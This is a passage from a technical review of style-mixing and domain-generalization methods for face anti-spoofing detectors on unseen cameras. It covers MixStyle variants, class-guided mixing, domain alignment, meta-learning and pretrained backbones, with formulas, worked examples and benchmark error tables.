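| Gaussian noise | 80 | 76 | 52 | 51 |
| Average of all 15 | 76.2 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 64.1 |

DSU improved results by only one point on brightness and two on contrast, but by 11 on pixelation, which is a spatial change. If the method helped only with gain and offset, brightness and contrast should have improved most. Texture channels may explain the mismatch, and ordinary training already handled brightness better than any other image change. The results fit the theory better when APR was also used, as DSU then improved contrast by seven points and did not change results on defocus blur or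 JPEG compression. Altering the images themselves reduced the average error about four times as much as DSU did, so adding blur and compression to the training images would probably also help when blurry or heavily compressed input is expected.

### Matching the whole distribution

The mean and deviation fully describe a set of values only if it follows a Gaussian distribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, plotted the values of a ResNet-18 channel and found shapes far from Gaussian. Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, also separated the four PACS domains clearly. Their method (EFDM) therefore transfers the whole distribution. It sorts the channel's values in both images and replaces the smallest value of *x* with the smallest of *y*, the second smallest with the second smallest,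 and so on. The version for training, EFDMix, blends the sorted values:

new value at the position of x₍ᵢ₎ = λ·x₍ᵢ₎ + (1 − λ)·y₍ᵢ₎

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value of *x*.

Suppose an input has the values 1, 4, 2, 3 and its partner has the values 10, 10, 30, 10, where the 30 is a bright spot. With λ = 0 for both methods, EFDMix gives 10, 30, 10, 10, and MixStyle gives about 3, 27, 11, 19. The MixStyle result has the partner's mean and standard deviation but not its pattern of one bright spot on an even background. Both methods place the highest value where the input was already highest, so EFDMix copies how much of the partner image is bright but not where the bright spot was.

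Sorting extends the gain-and-offset result to cameras that apply a tone curve, as many do to brighten shadows or flatten highlights. If the curve *g* always rises, it preserves the order of the values, so matching *x* to *g(x)* reproduces *g(x)* exactly, and blending the two gives a curve in between. Sorting cannot reproduce blur or moiré, which change the order of the values, or styles outside the range of the two images.

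EFDMix's measured gains over MixStyle are modest. With three training domains and domain labels, EFDMix reached 83.9% on PACS with a ResNet-18 and 86.9% with a ResNet-50, compared with 82.9% and 86.2% for MixStyle in the same experiments. The original MixStyle paper reported 83.7% with a ResNet-18, only 0.2 points below EFDMix. With one training domain and a ResNet-18, EFDMix reached 54.4% and MixStyle 51.7%. Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that matching the mean or the standard deviation alone improved on ordinary training, while matching both added more than a point. The extra sorting adds little time, with EFDMix taking 3.9 milliseconds for a 512 × 512 image and AdaIN 3.8.

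### Searching for difficult styles

Random changes spend much of their effort on styles that the network already handles. Adversarial style augmentation looks for styles on which it currently fails. (The word "adversarial" refers to this search during training and does not imply protection against a human attacker.) In the version from Zhong and colleagues, each image's colour means and deviations move one step in the direction that raises the loss L:

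μ⁺ = μ + η·∂L/∂μ

σ⁺ = σ + η·∂L/∂σ

where η is the step size. The network then trains on both the original image and the image with the new statistics. This is a gain and offset for each colour, applied to the pixels, where the simple camera model fits best, and nothing confines it to the range of the training images.

A ResNet-50 trained with the adversarial method on video-game scenes had a mean mIoU of 37.4% on three sets of real street scenes, compared with 34.6% for MixStyle and 27.4% for ordinary training. Random changes to the same feature statistics reached 33.1%, so the adversarial search accounts for less than half of the improvement over ordinary training. Training for all these networks also included colour changes and blur. Without those, the adversarial method fell to 35.3%, which again suggests that changing feature statistics does not replace changing the image directly.

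Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, moved the search into the feature maps. They kept DSU's formulas but learned the spreads s and t instead of measuring them in the batch. The filters train to lower the loss while the spreads train to raise it:

min over filters, max over s and t, of L

The results below all come from their paper and can be compared directly. The PACS figures are accuracies after training on one domain and testing on the other three, and the re-identification figures are mAP with OSNet.

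| Test | Ordinary | MixStyle | DSU | EFDMix | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 46.6 | 51.7 | 53.7 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| PACS, VGG16 | 50.4 | 51.8 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Market1501 → Duke | 27.9 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| Duke → Market1501 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 32.0 |

The adversarial method scores highest in every row, but its 11.6-point margin over MixStyle with a ResNet-50 probably overstates its advantage. The EFDM paper, which has the same first author, reports 58.6% for MixStyle in that setting instead of 55.5%, while its figures for ordinary training and EFDMix match those in the table. More than half of the margin comes from the runs trained on sketches alone. With three training domains, the method reached 87.0%, almost the same as the 86.9% reported for EFDMix in the EFDM paper. The gain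 from training on several varied source datasets, as in the MICO protocol, should therefore be smaller than the table suggests. The work remains a technical report because, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues explain on their code page, a similar idea had meanwhile appeared at a conference.

Choosing which statistics to change mattered more than how much to change them. Learning only the direction of the changes gave 64.9% with a ResNet-50, and learning only their overall size gave 61.6%, against 57.3% for DSU. The features still differed strongly between domains. A standard measure of that difference, which is 2 when a classifier can separate two domains perfectly, fell from 1.99 to 1.78 between paintings and sketches, which means the classifier still tells them apart about 94% of the time.

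An unrestricted search can produce style changes that harm the learned features. *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization* notes that altered styles can disturb what the network has learned from unaltered images, and mixes features to limit the damage. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026), which extends the idea to microscope images of cells, warns that poorly controlled changes can make the learned features collapse.

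The original experiments on DSU, EFDMix and the two adversarial methods cover object recognition, street scenes and person re-identification, but not attack detection. Face and voice detectors do use statistic mixing, but mostly in forms closer to MixStyle. The rankings above are therefore weak evidence about which variant would detect more printed photos captured with a new phone.

### Mixing as a penalty on sensitivity

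A short calculation shows what random statistics do to a detector. Let *z* be the detector's score before conversion into a probability *p*, and suppose that DSU changes only the channel means. If the changes are small and *z* depends linearly on the means, the average loss is approximately:

L + ½·p(1 − p)·Σ_c s_c²·(∂z/∂μ_c)²

The added term penalises the score's sensitivity to each channel's mean, weighted by the square of that mean's spread across the batch. For the same sensitivity, a channel with a spread of 5 incurs 25 times the penalty of one with a spread of 1. The network can reduce the penalty by relying on means that vary little, or on patterns across positions. MixStyle has a related effect, but its formula is more complicated because its changes pull each image towards the others and do not average to zero. Real changes are often large, so the calculation is a guide to the tendency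 rather than a prediction.

This tendency has two drawbacks for a detector. If a channel's mean is the same on all training cameras but shifts on a new one, the detector is hardly penalised for relying on it. And if a channel's mean varies because half the batch consists of attacks, the detector is penalised for using evidence it needs.

### Vision transformers

Many large pretrained image networks, including the InternViT-6B mentioned earlier, are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 face crop gives 196 tokens. Later layers update each token using all the others. Feature statistics are easy to adapt to these networks. The mean and standard deviation of each entry in the list, taken over the 196 tokens, replace those of a channel over its positions.

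It is less clear whether feature statistics capture style as well in a vision transformer as in a ResNet. The transformer computes each token as a weighted sum of a patch's pixels, so a gain and offset in the pixels initially just scale and shift the tokens. It then usually adds a fixed vector to mark each patch's position, which the camera's gain does not scale, and normalises each token separately. After a few layers, the tokens also contain information from the whole image, so changing their statistics may change the content, as it does in the last block of a ResNet.

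Zhou and colleagues call MixStyle independent of the architecture, but their main experiments used convolutional networks. The best evidence for transformers comes from *StyleAdv* (2023), which applies adversarial styles to both a ResNet and a large pretrained vision transformer. It was tested on recognising new classes from a few examples in unfamiliar kinds of images, and achieved the best published results at the time with both networks across eight target datasets. *SETA* (2024) instead augments the tokens directly. For a face detector built on a transformer, the choice of layers would need to be tested again, because the rule of mixing only in the first few residual blocks has no direct equivalent.

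## Keeping attack evidence intact while mixing

MixStyle assumes that style is irrelevant to the label. This is mostly true in object recognition, where a dog has the same label in a photo or a cartoon. But a printed photograph used to fool a phone's face unlock shows the owner's eyes, nose and mouth in the right places. The signs of the attack are the paper's texture, the printer's colours and the detail lost in printing, and much of this evidence is in the feature statistics that MixStyle changes.

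Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) show in *Domain Generalization via Shuffled Style Assembly for Face Anti-Spoofing* how easily style transfer moves attack evidence between images. With a live face as the content image and an attack as the style image, AdaIN makes the live face look like an attack. Earlier work used this method to create extra training data for detectors, which is sensible as long as the results are labelled as attacks. MixStyle does something similar inside the network, but the live face keeps its bona fide label.

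Mixing largely preserves some attack evidence, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the eyeholes in a cut photo, because these are patterns across positions.

### A printed face under the wrong label

Suppose a channel responds to paper grain. A bona fide face gives the values 1, 3, 1, 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. A print gives 3, 9, 3, 9, with mean 6 and standard deviation 3. The two become identical after normalisation, so only their statistics distinguish them. If they are partners and both draw λ = 0.1, the results are:

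- The bona fide face gets a mean of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.6 and a deviation of 2.8. Its values become 2.8, 8.4, 2.8, 8.4, and its label is still bona fide.
- The print gets a mean of 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4 and a deviation of 1.2. Its values become 1.2, 3.6, 1.2, 3.6, and its label is still attack.

In this channel, each face now resembles the other but has the wrong label for its new statistics.

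On unmixed features, the rule "a mean above 4 is an attack" is always right. MixStyle acts on half the batches. With equal numbers of both classes and random shuffling, half the partners belong to the other class, and half the draws give the partner more weight. The rule is therefore wrong for one in eight training inputs, which encourages the network to rely less on paper grain. In the earlier example with a phone and a webcam, the same effect usefully weakened a rule based on the camera. The formula mixes both cases in the same way because paper grain and sensor noise both raise the channel mean.

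### Class-guided MixStyle

Fang and Damer's class-guided MixStyle changes only the shuffle, so that each input mixes only with others of its own class, bona fide or attack. This requires class labels, which the training data already have, but no domain labels. In the example, the rule about paper grain stays correct for every input, because mixing two means on the same side of 4 gives another mean on that side.

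They compared the three ways of shuffling on the MICO protocol with a ResNet-18. The figures are HTER in per cent.

| Target dataset | Ordinary training | Random shuffle | Cross-domain shuffle | Class-guided shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | 15.48 | 10.71 | 11.67 | 10.95 |
| CASIA-FASD | 14.67 | 19.00 | 14.00 | 12.56 |
| Replay-Attack | 22.70 | 22.55 | 21.65 | 20.95 |
| OULU-NPU | 16.77 | 13.64 | 13.61 | 12.10 |
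| Average | 17.41 | 16.48 | 15.23 | 14.14 |

Class-guided shuffling has the lowest average error and the lowest error on three of the four targets. Random shuffling raised the error on CASIA-FASD by more than four points, to 19.00%. This fits Fang and Damer's concern that mixing across classes confuses the evidence, but such mixing cannot fully explain the increase. Cross-domain shuffling also ignores class labels and, in their balanced batches, should pair about half the inputs with the other class, yet it slightly lowered the error on CASIA-FASD. On the other three targets, random and cross-domain shuffling have the same average error, 15.6%. Some of the increase may be chance, since the comparison gives one figure per setting and no spread between runs.

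The evidence for class guidance is more consistent on Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU, where it lowered HTER by 0.7 to 1.6 points compared with the other two shuffles. On CASIA-FASD, its AUC was nearly the same as with ordinary training (93.15% against 93.17%), so the lower HTER there did not come from a better overall ranking of faces.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024) adopted the same restriction for the same reason in *Generalized Face Anti-spoofing via Finer Domain Partition and Disentangling Liveness-irrelevant Factors*. Their method replaces an image's statistics outright with those of another image of the same class, as MixStyle does when λ = 0. Their published algorithm evaluates the network on the target dataset during training and keeps the weights that perform best there, so their reported errors are not a fair measure of performance on an unseen camera.

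### Counterfactual interventions

Class-guided mixing is one half of Fang and Damer's full system, CF-PAD. The other half acts at the end of the network, where a ResNet-18 has reduced the face to 512 numbers, Z. During training, CF-PAD makes a damaged copy, Z̄, in one of three ways chosen at random for each batch: it sets a fifth of the numbers to zero, overwrites a fifth with neighbouring values, or shuffles the numbers. The classifier scores both versions, and the loss has two terms:

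loss = L(Y(Z), y) + 2 · L(Y(Z) − Y(Z̄), y)

Here Y(Z) is the pair of scores for bona fide and attack, and *y* is the correct label. Fang and Damer call the damage a counterfactual intervention, because Y(Z̄) is the pair of scores the network would have produced if those features had been different. The second term requires the difference between the two pairs to favour the correct class.

It is easiest to see what this does when the damage consists of zeros. If the classifier is linear, with weights W and a constant *b*, then:

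Y(Z) − Y(Z̄) = (WZ + b) − (WZ̄ + b) = W(Z − Z̄)

Z − Z̄ keeps only the features that were set to zero in Z̄. The second term therefore trains the network to give the right answer from about 102 randomly chosen features out of 512, which discourages it from depending on just a few. This does not separate causes from accidental cues, although the paper presents it as a way to find causal features. A camera's noise level could influence hundreds of the features and satisfy this term as easily as paper texture could.

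The interventions alone lowered the average HTER from 17.41% to 13.49%, slightly more than class-guided mixing alone did. Combining the two lowered it to 11.57%, with errors ranging from 8.11% on MSU-MFSD to 16.50% on Replay-Attack. Alternating between the three kinds of damage worked better than combining mixing with only one of them, which gave between 13.1% and 13.4%. Five other methods in Fang and Damer's comparison had lower averages than CF-PAD, though most used larger networks or more elaborate training.

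### More varied targets and fewer sources

CelebA-Spoof, the competition dataset described earlier, is harder than the MICO datasets, with far more people and some 3D mask attacks. After training on OULU-NPU, CASIA-FASD and MSU-MFSD, CF-PAD had an HTER of 23.5% on CelebA-Spoof, compared with 27.1% for ordinary training. The improvement is about as large as the one from class-guided mixing alone on MICO, but nearly one decision in four is still wrong when both classes have equal weight.

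Fang and Damer also trained on one dataset at a time, which gives twelve pairs of source and target. The average HTER fell from 25.01% to 22.03%, and the worst result from 42.22% to 34.00%. Three quarters of the total improvement came from just two pairs: CASIA-FASD to Replay-Attack (38.85% to 24.80%) and MSU-MFSD to CASIA-FASD (27.11% to 14.44%). Three pairs became worse:

| Source → target | Ordinary training, HTER (%) | CF-PAD, HTER (%) |
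|---|---|---|
| CASIA-FASD → OULU-NPU | 17.94 | 19.43 |
| Replay-Attack → MSU-MFSD | 18.81 | 24.76 |
| Replay-Attack → OULU-NPU | 28.42 | 31.70 |

Two of the three started from Replay-Attack, which was recorded with a single webcam. The average error across all three of its targets rose slightly, from 29.8% to 30.2%. This fits the finding on PACS that mixing within one domain achieves little. However, these networks also used the interventions, so the result does not isolate the effect of mixing.

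### What mixing within a class leaves unsolved

The attack class contains very different kinds of attack. If MixStyle mixes a printed photo with a tablet replay, the print can take on the replay's low level of paper grain while keeping its attack label. All channels share one λ, so the print also takes on the replay's high level in the channels that respond to screen stripes. Some evidence of an attack therefore remains, but the combination matches neither a real print nor a real screen. Mixing can also weaken evidence confined to a small area, because the new mean and standard deviation apply to the whole channel. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* that attack evidence varies greatly within attack types as well as between them, and may occupy only part of the face. Separating prints from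 replays before mixing would therefore not fully solve the problem.

Yang and colleagues handle this variety with a separate loss. It pulls the features of all live faces together, because live skin has similar properties everywhere. It pulls each attack's features only towards those of its own restyled copy, so the network does not have to learn similar features for prints and replays.

An accidental link between class and camera is a more serious problem for security. In the training set described earlier, 90% of attacks come from camera A and 90% of bona fide inputs come from camera B. Suppose that every attack is a print, and that one channel's mean reveals the camera and another's reveals paper grain. The table shows how often a rule based on each channel would be wrong during training, calculated like the one-in-eight figure above.

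| Partner in the shuffle | Paper-grain rule wrong (%) | Camera rule wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no mixing | 0 | 10 |
| any input | 12.5 | 20 |
| input from the other camera | 20.5 | 30 |
| input of the same class | 0 | 10 |
| same class, other camera | 0 | 30 |

Class-guided mixing protects the paper evidence completely but leaves the camera shortcut exactly as reliable as before. It usually pairs an attack from camera A with another attack from camera A, and the rare exchanges between cameras cancel out. Ordinary MixStyle weakens the shortcut but also damages the evidence.

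The last row combines both kinds of label and avoids both drawbacks in this simplified case. It needs some attacks from camera B, which here make up a tenth of all attacks and would have to serve as partners for the rest. If every attack came from camera A, no choice of partner within the class could break the link between camera and label. Fang and Damer did not test this combination, since one of their aims was to avoid domain labels. MICO does not test this weakness much either. In Replay-Attack, for example, the same webcam recorded both classes, so the camera does not reveal the label within that dataset.

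### Shuffled style assembly

Wang and colleagues deliberately used pairs from different classes. Their shuffled style assembly network (SSAN) first splits each image's features into two streams. The content stream is meant to hold what all faces share, such as the arrangement of facial features. A second small network is trained to predict from the content which dataset the image came from, and the content stream is trained to make that prediction fail. The style stream collects texture and brightness information from several layers, which includes both attack evidence and traces of the camera.

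SSAN then recombines the streams. Two small layers turn the style of image *j* into a scale γ and an offset β for each channel, and AdaIN applies them to the content of image *i*. Call the result S(i, j). The classifier trains only on S(i, i), in which content and style come from the same image. The shuffled versions enter a separate contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of features together and pushes others apart:

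L_contra = −Σᵢ e(i, j) · cos(S(i, i), S(i, j))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The term e(i, j) is +1 if the two images have the same class and −1 otherwise. Training blocks the gradients of S(i, i), so it adjusts only the shuffled version.

Suppose image *i* is a live face from a webcam. If its content receives the style of a live face from a phone, the loss pulls the result towards the original. If it receives the style of a print, the loss pushes the result away. The network therefore learns to ignore changes of camera but respond to signs of paper. MixStyle would have kept the bona fide label with either style.

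However, SSAN uses only the class labels to separate useful style from useless style. If most prints came from one camera, the loss would also push away that camera's style, and SSAN would learn the same shortcut that class-guided mixing leaves in place.

With a ResNet-18 feature extractor, SSAN had HTERs of 6.67% on MSU-MFSD, 10.00% on CASIA-FASD, 8.88% on Replay-Attack and 13.72% on OULU-NPU, an average of 9.8%. The average was 12.7% without the contrastive loss and 13.2% when the shuffled features were trained directly on class labels, so the softer contrastive comparison appears to be important. SSAN's 9.8% average is lower than CF-PAD's 11.57%, but the two papers used different training settings, and SSAN needs a label showing which dataset each training image came from.

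Wang and colleagues also built a larger test from twelve datasets. They trained on six and tested on the other six, then swapped the groups. With the threshold set to reject 1% of bona fide faces, SSAN, the best method they tested, caught on average 25.6% of attacks in one direction and 47.1% in the other, compared with 17.5% and 41.5% for an ordinary ResNet-18. The test datasets included masks and make-up as well as new cameras, so the results reflect new attacks as much as new capture conditions.

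### Style mixing in newer detectors

These results from 2022 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. *CPG-PAD* (2026) compares methods trained only on MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack. SSAN has an average HTER of 25.00% on the other two datasets, while the paper's own method, which guides the detector with text prompts, has 2.46%. Fang and Damer's ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 24.5% on the same two datasets and CF-PAD 20.9%, so SSAN's advantage with three sources seems to disappear with two. Recent detectors usually start from much larger pretrained networks, so better style mixing alone does not explain their much lower errors.

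Some of these detectors still mix statistics. *CFPL-FAS* (2024) uses the original formula and shuffles the whole batch to vary the style features from which it learns its prompts. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) mixes only within a class, in the vision transformer DINOv3. It adds a small network that splits each token into a style part and a content part, and it changes only the statistics of the style part. Fine-tuning adjusts only small added matrices and a few other weights, so most of the pretrained network stays fixed.

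DINOFAS provides a second, independent test of class guidance on MICO:

| Version of DINOFAS | Average HTER (%) |
|---|---|
| no mixing module | 13.32 |
| mixing regardless of class | 13.36 |
| mixing within a class | 9.09 |
| within a class, without the style–content split | 12.14 |
| within a class, in blocks 1 and 2 | 13.67 |
| within a class, in blocks 10 and 11 | 14.02 |

Mixing regardless of class was no better than not mixing. This result supports Fang and Damer's argument more strongly than their own figures do. Mixing worked best in the middle of the network, in blocks 4 and 6, whereas MixStyle works best in the early blocks of a ResNet.

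The four-point gain probably overstates the benefit of mixing. An ordinary classifier on the same pretrained network, with the same kind of fine-tuning, had an average HTER of 10.85%, which is better than DINOFAS without mixing. Part of the gain therefore comes from recovering losses caused by the rest of the design. On Replay-Attack, the complete system had an HTER of 17.25%, about twice the simpler classifier's 8.87%. The choice of blocks also appears to be based on results from the target datasets, as it was for MixStyle.

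DINOFAS did far better when the camera was the main change. Its average error was 0.17% in an OULU-NPU test that leaves out one phone at a time, compared with 9.09% on MICO. This suggests that a new phone is a much smaller obstacle than a new dataset.

Another way to protect attack evidence is to keep mixing away from it. In *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026) recorded live faces and silicone masks with camera glasses. Their detector has one branch for attack evidence and another for capture conditions such as blur and brightness. MixStyle acts only in the second branch, which the finished detector does not use. Further losses discourage the attack branch from encoding the same conditions.

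They trained this detector on people walking towards the glasses and tested it on people sitting in cars. The attack branch alone had an average error of 27.4%. Adding the capture branch without the losses that keep the two apart raised the error to 31.3%, while the full system reached 19.2%. Splitting the network therefore helped only when training enforced the separation. No version removed MixStyle alone, so the experiment does not show how much it contributed. MixStyle may work against the capture branch, which learns to recognise the capture conditions that mixing alters. The result is also very uncertain. There were only four masks, with one in each test set, and the 95% confidence interval for the full system's error runs from 0% to 99%.

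## Other training methods for face detectors on unseen cameras

MixStyle makes a detector less sensitive to the camera by varying the features it trains on. Other methods with the same aim remove information about the source dataset, simulate a change of dataset during training, or alter the training images. More recent detectors start from large pretrained networks, and the best have much lower errors on the MICO protocol than any of the earlier methods.

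### Hiding the dataset from a domain classifier

Adversarial alignment trains a detector's feature extractor against a domain classifier, a small network that learns to tell from the features which dataset an image came from. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain information about the camera, the room or the people that the detector may rely on. The feature extractor therefore learns to produce features on which the classifier fails.

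Shao, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-adversarial Discriminative Deep Domain Generalization for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, brought this idea to face PAD with a method called MADDG. It first trains a separate extractor Mᵢ on each source dataset *i* and then freezes it. A new extractor G trains on all the sources against one discriminator Dᵢ per dataset, whose task is to tell G's features from those of Mᵢ:

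min over G, max over all Dᵢ, of Σᵢ { E[log Dᵢ(G(x))] + E[log(1 − Dᵢ(Mᵢ(xᵢ)))] }

*x* is an image from any source, xᵢ is an image from dataset *i*, and E is the average over such images. A discriminator raises the sum by giving G's features a value near 1 and Mᵢ's features a value near 0. G lowers it by producing features that every discriminator classifies as coming from the frozen extractors. To do this for all the discriminators at once, G needs features that the datasets share. Shao and colleagues give the visible screen bezel in CASIA-FASD's replays as an example of a cue that G should learn to ignore.

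Two more losses support the alignment. One pulls images of the same class together, within and across datasets. The other trains the network to estimate depth, with a face-shaped depth map as the target for live faces and a flat one for attacks. Training is complicated because it alternates between two phases and every source needs an extra extractor and discriminator, but the finished detector does not need these extra networks.

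Alignment can also destroy evidence of an attack. Suppose attacks make up 50% of dataset A and 80% of dataset B, and the features separate attacks from bona fide faces perfectly. With equal numbers of images from both datasets, a domain classifier that labels every attack "B" and every bona fide face "A" is right 65% of the time. The extractor can reduce this to 50% only by making attacks and bona fide faces harder to tell apart. Balancing training batches so that each dataset has the same share of attacks removes this conflict, but a similar one remains when the datasets contain different kinds of attack.

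### Aligning only bona fide faces

A bona fide face is always a real person in front of a camera, whereas one dataset's attacks may be glossy prints and another's tablet replays. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Side Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing*, therefore conjecture that bona fide faces differ much less between datasets than attacks do. Their method, SSDG, shows the domain classifier only bona fide faces:

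L = −E[log D_d(G(x))]

Here *x* is a bona fide face from dataset *d*, and D_d is the probability the domain classifier assigns to that dataset. Training updates the domain classifier to lower this loss and the extractor to raise it. With three sources of equal size, a classifier that has learned nothing useful is right a third of the time, and its loss is log 3, about 1.1.

A gradient reversal layer lets both networks train in the same pass. It leaves the features unchanged but multiplies the gradient passed back to the extractor by −λ. λ rises from 0 at the start to 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point, so the domain classifier has little influence on the features while it is still untrained.

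SSDG treats the attacks in the opposite way. With three source datasets, it sorts the images into four categories: all bona fide faces together, and the attacks of each dataset separately. A triplet loss then compares an image *a* with an image *p* from its own category and an image *n* from another:

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.1

Lowering this loss moves bona fide faces from all datasets closer together and pushes each dataset's attacks away from everything else. Because the loss separates attacks by dataset, it also encourages the network to keep information about how each dataset recorded them. If a dataset used one camera for attacks and another for bona fide faces, SSDG would not stop the detector from recognising the attack camera.

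The evidence for single-side alignment is weaker than its reputation suggests. With a small convolutional network like MADDG's, SSDG had an average HTER of 20.8% on MICO, compared with 23.1% for MADDG. When Jia and colleagues removed one component at a time, the average rose to 24.3% without the triplet loss, 25.0% without the domain classifier, and 25.8% without normalisation, which scales each feature vector and set of classifier weights to length 1. Normalisation treats attacks and bona fide faces the same way, yet it made the largest contribution, and without it SSDG did worse than MADDG. Replacing the small network with a ResNet-18 lowered the average from 20.8% to 11.3%, almost twice the effect of normalisation.

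### Rehearsing a change of dataset

Meta-learning, in the form that PAD uses, repeats the MICO test on a small scale within each training step. With three source datasets, a step holds one of them out and uses the other two for a trial update. The procedure is:

1. Compute the loss L_S on the other datasets and make a trial update of the weights: θ′ = θ − α∇L_S(θ).
2. Compute the loss L_T(θ′) on the held-out dataset with the trial weights.
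3. Return to the original weights θ and change them so that both L_S(θ) and L_T(θ′) fall.

The next step holds out another dataset chosen at random. For a small step size α, the held-out loss is approximately:

L_T(θ′) ≈ L_T(θ) − α · ∇L_S(θ) · ∇L_T(θ)

The last product is positive when a change that helps on the training datasets also helps on the held-out one. Meta-learning therefore favours weights for which learning from one dataset improves performance on another. Each training step is slower because the final update has to account for the trial update.

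*Regularized Fine-grained Meta Face Anti-spoofing* (2019) introduced RFM, which simulates several such changes of dataset at once during training. RFM's average HTER on MICO was 17.0%.

RFM requires a label for the dataset each image came from. A company that has collected faces from thousands of users' phones has no such labels, and it is unclear what should count as a domain. *Generalizable Representation Learning for Mixture Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces D²AM, which sorts images into domains without dataset labels. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each image's feature channels at several layers, the same statistics that MixStyle mixes. It then groups images with similar statistics and holds out one group in each training step.

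As in MixStyle, these statistics can contain attack evidence, so the groups might separate bona fide faces from attacks instead of one camera from another. To prevent this, D²AM uses only the half of the channels that matter least for the bona fide/attack decision, trains those channels so that a classifier using them does no better than chance, and groups bona fide faces and attacks separately before pairing the groups. It repeats the grouping in every epoch (pass through the training data) because the features change as the network learns.

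D²AM had an average HTER of 16.1%, slightly below RFM's, but its error on CASIA-FASD was higher (21.0% against 20.3%). This suggests that dataset labels are not essential, but it does not show that learned groups are better, because the methods also differ in other ways. Grouping cannot add variety that the data lack, so if every source camera produces sharp images, no held-out group will prepare the detector for blurred ones.

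### Updates on which the datasets agree

Gradient alignment directly encourages the gradients from different datasets to agree. Suppose a detector has one weight for paper texture and another for overall brightness. To reduce the loss on dataset A, the weights should change by +1 and +3, and for dataset B by +1 and −1. Ordinary training averages these and changes both weights by +1, although the change in the brightness weight makes results on B worse. The dot product of the two gradients, 1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2, is negative, which shows that they conflict. A simple form of gradient alignment changes only the texture weight, on which the datasets agree. Other forms add a term to the loss that rewards agreement.

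GAC-FAS, a 2024 method based on gradient alignment, has an average HTER of 6.5%, the lowest of the image-only methods in a comparison by Feng and colleagues. However, aligning gradients across the source datasets does not guarantee that the detector will work on the target dataset. According to Shao and colleagues, the replays in MSU-MFSD, Replay-Attack and CASIA-FASD all used iPads, among other devices, whereas OULU-NPU used a Dell monitor and a MacBook screen. Gradients from the first three datasets could all push the detector towards a cue peculiar to iPad screens, which would be useless on OULU-NPU. Adversarial alignment and meta-learning have the same weakness, because they keep whatever the source datasets share.

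In *Adaptive Mixture of Experts Learning for Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that these methods also discard useful information. Features specific to one training dataset would help if the new camera closely resembled a camera in that dataset. Their detector adds a small block of layers for each source dataset to a shared network and gives the most weight to the blocks whose features best match the new image. But the weights always add up to 1, so features specific to some training dataset affect the decision even when the new camera resembles none of the training cameras.

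### Simulating cameras and attacks in the image

The methods so far work on features or on the training procedure. FAS-Aug, a set of eight image augmentations from 2024, changes the pixels instead. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the augmentations fall into three groups with different rules for the label:

| What the change imitates | Examples | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| faults in taking the picture | hand trembling, low resolution | unchanged |
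| traces of printing | colour distortion | attack |
| traces of a display | moiré patterns | attack |

FAS-Aug keeps the bona fide label for a live face with simulated hand trembling but relabels a live face with simulated moiré as an attack. MixStyle cannot add moiré stripes or change the label. FAS-Aug can also simulate conditions outside the range of the training data, such as a camera blurrier than any in it.

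Camera faults and attack traces partly overlap, although the label rules treat them as distinct. A cheap camera can distort colours the way a printer does, so a detector trained to treat distorted colour as a sign of attack may reject the camera's owner. The simulation also has to be realistic. If the artificial stripes are more regular than real moiré, the network can learn to recognise the simulation instead of a screen.

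Patch-wise data augmentation (PDA), which Feng and colleagues combine with FAS-Aug, teaches the network to find evidence in small areas. PDA replaces some patches of an attack image with the corresponding patches of a live face. The network must label the inserted patches as live, and both the remaining patches and the whole image as attack. A further loss applies these patch labels and gives more weight to the patches that most influence the network's decision.

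### Fifteen pretrained networks compared

A detector can also start from a network pretrained on a very large and varied collection of images. Such a network may represent fine texture well under many capture conditions, so a few thousand face recordings could be enough to train it to distinguish skin from paper. Feng and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 15 pretrained networks. They fine-tuned each on three MICO datasets and tested it on the fourth, leaving out FAS-Aug, PDA and the patch loss to compare the pretrained networks themselves. The table shows ten of the networks.

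| Network | Pretraining | Average AUC (%) | Lowest AUC on any target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with Registers | images without labels | 96.25 | 93.83 |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 95.55 | 91.05 |
| Swin Transformer | labelled images | 95.46 | 92.44 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 95.41 | 92.20 |
| DINOv3 | images without labels | 95.14 | 89.21 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 93.97 | 91.81 |
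| MobileViT | labelled images | 91.36 | 82.92 |
| ConvNeXt | labelled images | 90.22 | 84.26 |
| MAE | images without labels | 90.08 | 84.06 |
| DeiT-base | labelled images | 81.14 | 75.17 |

The best model is a vision transformer with a few extra tokens, called registers. Ordinary vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image in background patches, which then attract a lot of attention. Registers give the network another place for that information, so its attention to the patches becomes smoother and small traces of an attack stand out better. Here they raised AUC by 0.7 points over the same network without them, and by almost three points on Replay-Attack, the most difficult target for both.

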